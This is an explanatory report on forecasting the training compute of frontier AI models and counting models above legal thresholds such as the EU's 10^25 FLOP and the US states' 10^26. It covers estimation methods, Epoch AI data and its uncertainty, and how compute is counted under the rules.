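# Forecasting frontier AI training compute and model counts from uncertain reported data

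## What is being forecast and why the starting figures are uncertain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A training run of roughly that size costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

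A compute figure also depends on which work it counts. Developers run experiments before the main training run, some runs fail, and developers usually train the model further afterwards to adjust its behaviour. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is one of the two main published attempts to project the number of large models. It groups research experiments with inference, the compute a finished model uses to produce its answers, rather than with the training of released models. Adding the experiments to the training total gives a larger figure for the same model.

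Forecasters use these figures to predict the training compute of the largest run at a future date and the number of models that will have passed a given amount of compute by then. The frontier is the largest run known or estimated at a given date. Other uses of the word cause some confusion. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Several US state laws apply the label to any model above a fixed amount of training compute, so a model can keep the legal label long after larger runs have overtaken it.

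The amount that a model has to pass can be an absolute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, or a frontier-relative one, such as a tenth of the largest run so far, which rises as the runs grow. The choice matters a good deal. Kumar and Manning project that the number of new models above an absolute threshold will be larger each year than the year before, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run stays about level. (Their headline totals for absolute thresholds are cumulative and their frontier-relative ones are yearly, so the two do not compare directly.)

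### The growth formula

The simplest projection of the largest run assumes that it grows by the same factor every year:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

The base figure, C₀, is the compute of the largest run at the start date. The growth factor g multiplies that figure each year, and t is the time in years. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time, ln 2 / ln g. At 5x a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 1.609, or 0.43 of a year, which is about 5.2 months. At 4x a year, it is six months.

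Two of Epoch AI's estimates show how the formula fits actual models. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is 22 times the estimate for GPT-4, released 23 months earlier, which means compute grew almost exactly 5x a year between the two. The result is this neat partly by luck, since halving the GPT-4 estimate would give 7.2x a year and doubling it would give 3.5x.

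Training compute also rises in jumps, while the formula assumes smooth growth. If compute grew 5x a year from GPT-4, it would pass 10^26 FLOP around March 2024. But in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the earliest model above that amount is Grok-3, which came eleven months later and used 4.6 times that amount.

### Thresholds in law

Most of the interest in counting models comes from laws that impose duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission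 can also decide to place a model below that threshold in the category.

According to the timeline in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), these rules have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

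The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. In July 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states on a plan to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local firms, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts in favour of a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2026), who wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months. The July 2026 text keeps 10^25. Any forecast of how many models will be above the EU threshold in, say, 2028 therefore depends on assumptions about what the Commission will do as well as about training compute.

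The usual threshold in the United States is ten times higher. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the initial training (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). In 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its thresholds closely track those of the other two. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*). The heavier duties in California and Illinois fall only on large developers, which California defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

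There is no comprehensive federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, also uses 10^26 and would stop states from imposing some of the duties they have just enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control measure that also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and placed requirements on "controlled models" above it. Kumar and Manning built their 10^26 count with that rule in mind and published it in April 2025. In May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework, days before companies would have had to comply. The count is still useful, but it is now relevant to the state laws and whatever Congress passes.

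The number of models above a threshold can also be higher or lower than the number of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that a model available only in China falls outside EU and US rules, and that it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose under the AI Act. The count may be too low because a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases, and no public dataset can include a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

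The figures also depend on how modifications are counted. Epoch AI counts a base model and the variants trained on top of it as one model. The California rule adds further training to the compute already used, so a developer that puts 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training into a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the rule's threshold.

### What developers no longer publish

The formula needs a value for C₀, but the developers with the largest runs mostly do not supply one. Outsiders therefore estimate it from what the developer has disclosed or, if that isn't possible, from the model's test results.

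Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is an easy case because its parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside the model) and the size of its training dataset are public. Epoch AI calculates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from these two numbers and labels the figure high-precision. Inflection AI stated the total for Inflection-2 directly in its announcement, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

By contrast, the evidence behind compute estimates for Google's models has become weaker with successive releases. In Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra draws partly on known hardware details, while the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro relies on benchmark scores alone. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no estimates and are included on the judgement that their training probably exceeded the threshold, given Google's resources and the models' abilities. OpenAI's models follow a similar pattern.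 The GPT-4 estimate used training hardware and duration, the GPT-4o estimate used benchmarks, and o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 have no estimates.

Secrecy explains only part of those blanks. The fallback method, estimating training compute from test scores, also became less reliable at about the time forecasters needed it most. Models such as o1 and o3 use extra compute while they answer, so a high score no longer indicates a particular amount of training compute. Newer models also get more out of each FLOP, so an estimate based on an older relationship between scores and compute would be too high.

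The share of notable base models with a compute value has, if anything, risen over the long run, though many of the values are Epoch AI's own estimates, not disclosures. Since 2010 the number with a value has grown by 18% a year, against 12% for all notable base models, and in 2023 Epoch AI had values for 44 of the 70 that met its notability criteria. Disclosure is weaker for the largest models. In the list of 33, every figure that Epoch AI calculated from a parameter count and a dataset size is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP or lower, about a ninth of the Grok-3 estimate. With few exceptions, the developers who publish enough for a direct calculation are not the ones whose models set C₀.

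Grok-3 has the largest estimate in that list, at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI worked it out from training time, available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk, and also labels it high-precision. The next largest is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI calls speculative. That estimate comes from a chain of comparisons with Anthropic's smaller models and has a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Epoch AI is unsure whether the model exceeds the US threshold.

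The list stops at mid-2025. Estimates for closed frontier models of 2026 may exist elsewhere, but a forecaster who relies on this list has to extrapolate from Grok-3. For November 2026, 21 months after Grok-3, an annual growth factor of 4 gives 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP and a factor of 5 gives 7.7 × 10^27. No observation from 2026 supports either number. Any error in the Grok-3 figure also affects every later value proportionally, so a starting figure that is double the true value doubles the whole forecast.

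So little is on the record that informed writers can disagree about basic facts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) above the current generation. This is almost certainly wrong, because it would put the newest models well below GPT-4. Even if the Grok-3 estimate were too high by a factor of three, the margin Epoch AI allows for its most reliable records, the model would still be at 1.5 × 10^26. But xAI would have to publish a total to settle the point.

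### Projections and forecasts

The November 2026 figures above are projections, calculated on the condition that the base figure, growth factor and other assumptions hold. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the actual figures may differ. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so the forecaster also has to endorse the assumptions or give them probabilities.

Published work tends to mix the two. Epoch AI's report on compute thresholds contains conservative, median and aggressive projections to 2030. The median one continues historical trends in investment and in the number of models, and the other two are meant as plausible extremes. None has a probability attached. The shaded 80% intervals around each projection reflect uncertainty only in the inputs that all three share, such as how long a training run lasts. By 2027 the conservative and aggressive projections already differ by a factor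 of eight in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, and the scenarios give a regulator deciding how many staff to hire no basis for choosing between them.

Epoch AI also collected forecasts from 13 of its staff on 24 March 2025. It asked how much money would go into the largest training run in 2028 and how many models would come close to the largest run in 2027, with a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for each. The scenario paths roughly pass through the average answers. This gives limited reassurance, because the respondents work at the organisation that built the scenarios.

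Judgement also affected the scenarios in another way. When the team added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need in 2030, the median and aggressive totals looked unreasonably high, so they lowered the investment input, whereas a pure extrapolation would have kept the original figure. The median scenario is therefore somewhere between a projection and a forecast, because the team adjusted the trend towards what they found believable.

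Kumar and Manning use the word "forecast" in their title and give 90% intervals, which reflect uncertainty about quantities in their forecasting model, such as the growth of total compute. The intervals also depend on the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. If that pattern changes, the true count can fall outside the interval much more than 10% of the time.

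The laws themselves could help break the trend. Kumar and Manning note that compliance costs may make companies less willing to release models above a threshold in places that have one. Data from 2017 to 2023 contain very little information about this effect because the AI Act's duties for such models began only in August 2025.

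## Estimating the training compute of a model whose developer has not disclosed it

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a closed model by multiplying its size by the amount of training data, or by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran. If they can do neither, they can work backwards from something that compute should affect, such as test scores or the developer's spending. In *Estimation*, a part of its database documentation, Epoch AI prefers the estimate from size and data where both are known, because the hardware estimate usually needs a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

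### Parameters and tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer runs each token through the model to get a prediction (the forward pass) and then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the computer has to calculate two things at each layer, the change to the layer's own parameters and the error signal for the layer before it, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. That makes 6 FLOP in total:

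C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula 6PD estimates training compute in FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This matches the figure in Epoch AI's dataset, but Epoch AI used the same formula, so the match only confirms the arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides a better check. The short formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text, and this compute grows with the length of the text. The study's detailed calculation includes it and gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula's estimate is about 6% too low.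 The gap is small because only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used about 8,000. A model trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

Many recent models are sparse. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks, so P should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. Take a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens. The active count gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. An outsider who knew only the total count and used it for P would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and 15 times too high.

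Repeated data can cause an even larger error. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens. D counts every pass, so it is about 10 trillion tokens, and leaving out the repeats would make the estimate 164 times too low. Units can cause a smaller error, because some papers count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total.

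When the inputs are published, the formula is usually accurate to within several percent for a dense language model. If one input is a guess, the full error in that guess carries over to the estimate.

### Chips and time

The hardware count needs no knowledge of the model itself:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60%. Published values include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

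GPT-4 is a useful example because its chip count comes from the press. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Patel and Wong that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The Commission's guidelines put the peak speed of an A100 at 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Large runs usually last two to four months, so 90 days is a reasonable middle value, and 40% is in the middle of Epoch AI's range for utilisation:

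25,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement between the two estimates supports the method but is weak evidence that the result is correct, since both calculations depend on second-hand reports. Two months of training at 20% utilisation would give 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and four months at 60% would give 4.7 × 10^25. The lower figure is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it requires both training time and utilisation to be at the bottom of their ranges.

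An outsider can also get the peak speed wrong, because it depends on the number format. A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so assuming the wrong format puts the estimate off by a factor of two. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one chip and one week of training but not the format or whether training used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

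Erben and colleagues report that the two counts are close when the developer has published all the inputs, and within a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of them. The chip count is also uncertain, because press reports often describe a whole cluster and a developer may use only part of it for a given run.

### Scores, spending and clusters

When neither count is possible, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each of several tests, such as MMLU and GPQA (sets of exam-style questions), it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across all the tests as its estimate. It only uses comparison models that are at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family, because the closed models probably are too.

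Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute from the data and estimating their compute as if it were undisclosed. For the last three rows, it removed the whole Llama-3 family at once.

| Model removed | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
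| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates are too high, and two of those place a model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP when its actual training compute was below it. Seven tests are too few to establish a bias, but a tendency to overestimate would inflate any count of models above the threshold.

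Analysts can also estimate training compute from spending. Dividing the cost of a run by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Suppose a developer spent $30 million on a run using Nvidia H100 chips, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. That buys 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At $3 per chip-hour, the estimate falls to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from a known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, and it derived a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

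The price a developer charges users is weaker evidence. Models with more active parameters cost more to run, but the price also includes an unknown profit margin and is not directly related to the amount of training data.

Some estimates depend on another model's estimate. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI is right about GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 and had probably used at least as much compute as that model. The adjustment is reasonable, but it moves Inflection-2.5 from below the EU threshold to the threshold.

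A cluster's size gives a rough ceiling on a model's training compute. Erben and colleagues note that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Running all of them for four months at 50% utilisation would produce about 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The actual amount is harder to estimate, because the developer may use far less than the ceiling. Epoch AI put GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP partly because OpenAI had more hardware by then and the model did better than GPT-4.5. That is probably right for such a low threshold, but the same reasoning would fail to rank models by training compute, since GPT-5 appears to have used less than GPT-4.5.

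### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each record in its database. A "Confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI has defined these ranges as 90% intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. They extend about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude to each side.

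The confidence grade depends on how much the estimator had to assume. If the developer reports the compute, or every input to it, the record is Confident. A missing utilisation figure doesn't change that, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. Larger gaps, such as the unknown format for MedBERT, can lower a record to Likely. Speculative records rely mostly on plausible ranges for inputs that nobody outside the developer has confirmed. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that mentions only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

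Forecasters who use the grades as error bars may overstate the uncertainty in a model's compute. Each grade describes the most uncertain of three recorded values (compute, parameter count and dataset size), so a poorly known parameter count can lower the grade of a model whose compute is fairly well known. The grades are also coarse. Llama 3.1-405B's grade allows a factor of 3, although two calculations of its compute differ by 6%. Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4 spans a factor of four from end to end, while the model's Speculative grade would allow a factor of almost 1,000.

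### Combining estimates

Every method multiplies uncertain inputs, so the errors are multiplicative too, and it makes sense to combine estimates on a log scale. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ordinary average of the two ends of the range is 5.6 × 10^25, while the midpoint on a log scale is 3.3 × 10^25, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10^25.

To combine several estimates, a forecaster can describe each one by a median and a factor f, where the 90% interval runs from the median divided by f to the median times f. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the standard deviation is:

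σ = ln f / 1.645

The combined median comes from averaging the estimates' logarithms with weights of 1/σ², which gives tighter estimates more influence. The combined standard deviation is one over the square root of the sum of the weights.

Llama 3.1-405B is a good test case because its training compute is known. Suppose Meta had published only its chip count, 16,384 H100s. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a run of two to four months and utilisation of 20% to 60%, the hardware formula gives a range from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The midpoint on a log scale is 4.1 × 10^25, with a factor of 2.4 to each side. The benchmark estimate, from the test in which Epoch AI removed only this model, is 2.6 × 10^25, and a factor of 5 is a cautious allowance for its error. Combining the two, with about three times as much weight on the hardware estimate, gives a median of 3.7 × 10^25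 and a 90% interval from 1.7 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25.

The actual figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate came that close by luck. The interval is more useful, and its upper end is still almost five times its lower end, even with two methods and a reliable chip count.

The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent. Two newspaper estimates that come from the same leak should count as one. So should two estimates that both use GPT-4 as their reference point, because an error in the GPT-4 figure would shift both, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

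### What belongs in the total

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which compute to count. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updates its parameters. The rule is broad, and it is hard to tell whether several kinds of compute fall under it.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is probably the most important of these for recent models. After pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the developer generates 100 attempts of equal length and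 trains on 10, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. Applying the 6 × P × D formula to the training tokens would count only the 60 units used for training.

The Commission has no separate rule for these attempts, but its general rule seems to cover them because they clearly contribute to capabilities. However, it excludes the compute used to train the reward model, an auxiliary model that scores the attempts. Epoch AI includes pretraining in its main compute figure and records fine-tuning in a separate column. Anyone comparing an Epoch AI figure with a legal threshold therefore has to check whether it includes later training.

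The Commission and its outside experts disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model has written for use in training. The Commission counts this compute unless the data are publicly accessible, and it includes discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out under their own test, partly because an auditor can hardly tell synthetic text from human text or identify the model that wrote it. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total.

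Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about how to count reused models. If a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's approach gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because combining models draws on existing abilities and doesn't necessarily create new ones. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they see no evidence so far that this would become common.

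In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model toward the small model's total, so a distilled model can be far more capable than one would expect from its total.

The Commission excludes failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research whose only benefit is what people learn from it. It doesn't say whether to count a main training run that the developer abandons, but the general rule would seem to exclude the run if nothing from it goes into the released model. A hardware count based on a company's total chip-hours would include it. Ordinary breakdowns matter much less. Meta's chips failed about every three hours while it trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

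### The Commission's calculation rules

The guidelines let providers use either the hardware formula or a count based on the model's architecture, which is approximately 6 × P × D for some large dense language models. Providers must count every operation equally, whatever its number format, but may leave out recomputation, which means repeating part of the forward pass to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so a hardware count that includes recomputation can be up to a third higher than the architecture count for the same run.

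Whatever method the provider uses, its estimate should in its best judgement be accurate to within 30%, and it should document its assumptions. If it reports a total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold. Outsiders' estimates are rarely this accurate. Even someone who knew everything about a run except its utilisation, and assumed 40% when the true value could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, would only just meet the standard.

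Utilisation also matters for a lower threshold in the guidelines. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. One of the models it used to justify this figure is an image generator whose training took 200,000 A100 chip-hours. That comes to just above 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%, but only 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range.

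According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The Commission also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that cutoff would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

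### GPT-4, GPT-4o and Grok 4

The estimate of GPT-4's training compute has barely changed. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) put the open model Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4, which implies roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Epoch AI's June 2025 list gives 2.1 × 10^25, and the difference is within rounding. This stability shouldn't count as confirmation, because the estimate still depends on second-hand reports about hardware and training duration. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about how far to trust the estimate. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" record, but the June 2025 list labels it "low-precision", which indicates more confidence than the "speculative" label in the same list.

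Larger changes came from adding estimates for models that had none. Rahman and colleagues kept a separate table of 86 models, including Claude 3, that might have exceeded 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had published too little for an estimate. By June 2025, Epoch AI had estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. Anthropic still hadn't released the missing details, but Epoch AI had become willing to use weaker evidence.

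The GPT-4o figure of 3.8 × 10^25 also comes from benchmark scores. It happens to equal the figure for Llama 3.1-405B, but the two are based on very different evidence. With the factor of 5 from the trial above, the 90% interval for GPT-4o runs from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^26. This gives a probability of about 90% that the model is above the EU threshold and about 16% that it is above the American one.

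Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a month after Epoch AI's list, so the list has no figure or grade for it. The figure in circulation is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which deserves more caution than Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. A total of this size is feasible: by the hardware formula, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would have taken about 135 days to train Grok-3 and about 146 to train Grok 4.

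The Grok 4 figure depends heavily on what it includes. If xAI started from a base model of Grok-3's size and used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total would be about 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it used a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, the total would be about 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The 9% gap between the two published figures is far smaller than the error in either, so they can't show whether xAI's largest run grew between February and July 2025.

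## Counting the models above a threshold today

### What counts as one model

Epoch AI's projection counts distinct training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one. Epoch AI chose this rule because there may be a great many post-trained variants, which outsiders would struggle to track, though it accepts that some could matter in their own right.

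The European Commission counts a modified model separately if the modification used more than a third of the original compute, so its count can differ from Epoch AI's. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and five other companies each modify it using another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute. Epoch AI would count one model and the Commission six. If each company used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20%, both would count one.

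Epoch AI's rule is hard to apply when a developer doesn't reveal what it built a model on. The June 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 probably started from a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they started from GPT-4o, all three count as one model under the rule, and the list is two entries too long. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time. Removing Behemoth, o1 and o3 leaves 30 models. Also removing the three video generators, which the AI Act may not cover, leaves 27.

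Published charts can add a further error. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) sorts Epoch AI's models by field and lists a model that works in two fields under both, so adding up the fields to get a yearly total counts some models twice.

### Which models get into the dataset

Epoch AI's database accepts any machine-learning model that someone has actually trained and that has reliable documentation. Both of the main count projections use a smaller set, the notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a notable model meets at least one of these criteria:

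- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

These criteria have changed. Kumar and Manning used an older version that required only 1,000 citations and had a flat cost limit of $1 million. Epoch AI's documentation changelog has no entry for the change, and its public FAQ still gives the figure of 1,000. Copies of the notable models data from different years may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to AI development.

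Because of the 1% rule, a count of notable models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP may already leave out some of the cheaper ones. If all developers pay about the same per FLOP, 1% of the cost means 1% of the compute. With Grok-3 as the largest run, that is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so every model above 10^25 qualifies on cost. Once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, a model just above 10^25 has to qualify in some other way. Growth of 4x a year from Grok-3 would have taken the largest run past 10^27 in the second half of 2025.

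Epoch AI ran a separate search for its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and checked other developers more briefly. It also looked at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and at top scores on benchmarks and leaderboards. To find models from lesser-known labs, it picked out any language model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. On two Chinese leaderboards, it checked every model that outscored models just under the threshold, such as Llama-3 70B. It then estimated the training compute of each candidate.

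Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 did better in user tests, and both companies had more hardware than such a run would need, so Epoch AI put them on the list. Kling and Seedance also performed well, but Epoch AI placed them among 22 further models that it believes took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, though it can't confidently rule them out.

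The search should find nearly every large model that its developer has promoted, but it is more likely to miss a model that a company sells to business customers without publishing any scores.

### How much is missing

Coverage gets worse further below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and 84 of the notable models had a compute estimate. Epoch AI's projection uses only notable models with estimates, so at this threshold it starts from about a quarter of the known models.

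Near the frontier, missing compute estimates are probably a bigger problem than the notability criteria, because the largest models nearly always qualify as notable. Only 63% of the notable base models from 2023 have a compute estimate, but Epoch AI argues that this gap will matter less over time. If historical growth rates continue, 61 of 88 notable models will have estimates in 2025, and 140 of 155 (90%) will have them in 2030. That increase seems unlikely while the largest developers publish less than they used to, unless Epoch AI accepts weaker evidence.

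Later totals are larger but not directly comparable with the 324. Epoch AI's *Records* describes a database of 3,731 models, of which 1,429 have a compute figure, 1,128 are notable and 521 are labelled as having used, or possibly having used, at least 10^23 FLOP. Because the label includes possible cases, some of the increase from 324 to 521 could come from a looser definition. The 521 is more comparable with the April 2024 count by Rahman and colleagues, which included 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and 86 possible ones, 167 in all.

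### Reporting lag

New models also enter the database late. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Some models become notable much later, because a paper can take years to collect enough citations.

Comparing two copies of the database shows how late entries affect recent counts. In the copy that Epoch AI used in 2025, the yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate falls slightly after 2021. In a copy from a year before, the number of notable models starts to fall even earlier. A real decline would have started in the same year in both copies, so late entries probably explain at least part of the fall. Epoch AI thinks the fall is mostly a data problem but doesn't rule out a real decline.

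Kumar and Manning saw the same thing in the data for 2024. Their copy had noticeably few small models for that year, so they left 2024 out when they fitted their forecasting model. Large models are less affected, since their training cost makes them notable as soon as they come out. Our World in Data also marks its 2026 figures as incomplete, with the last update on 7 March. (Population forecasters have methods for correcting recent years for late entries.)

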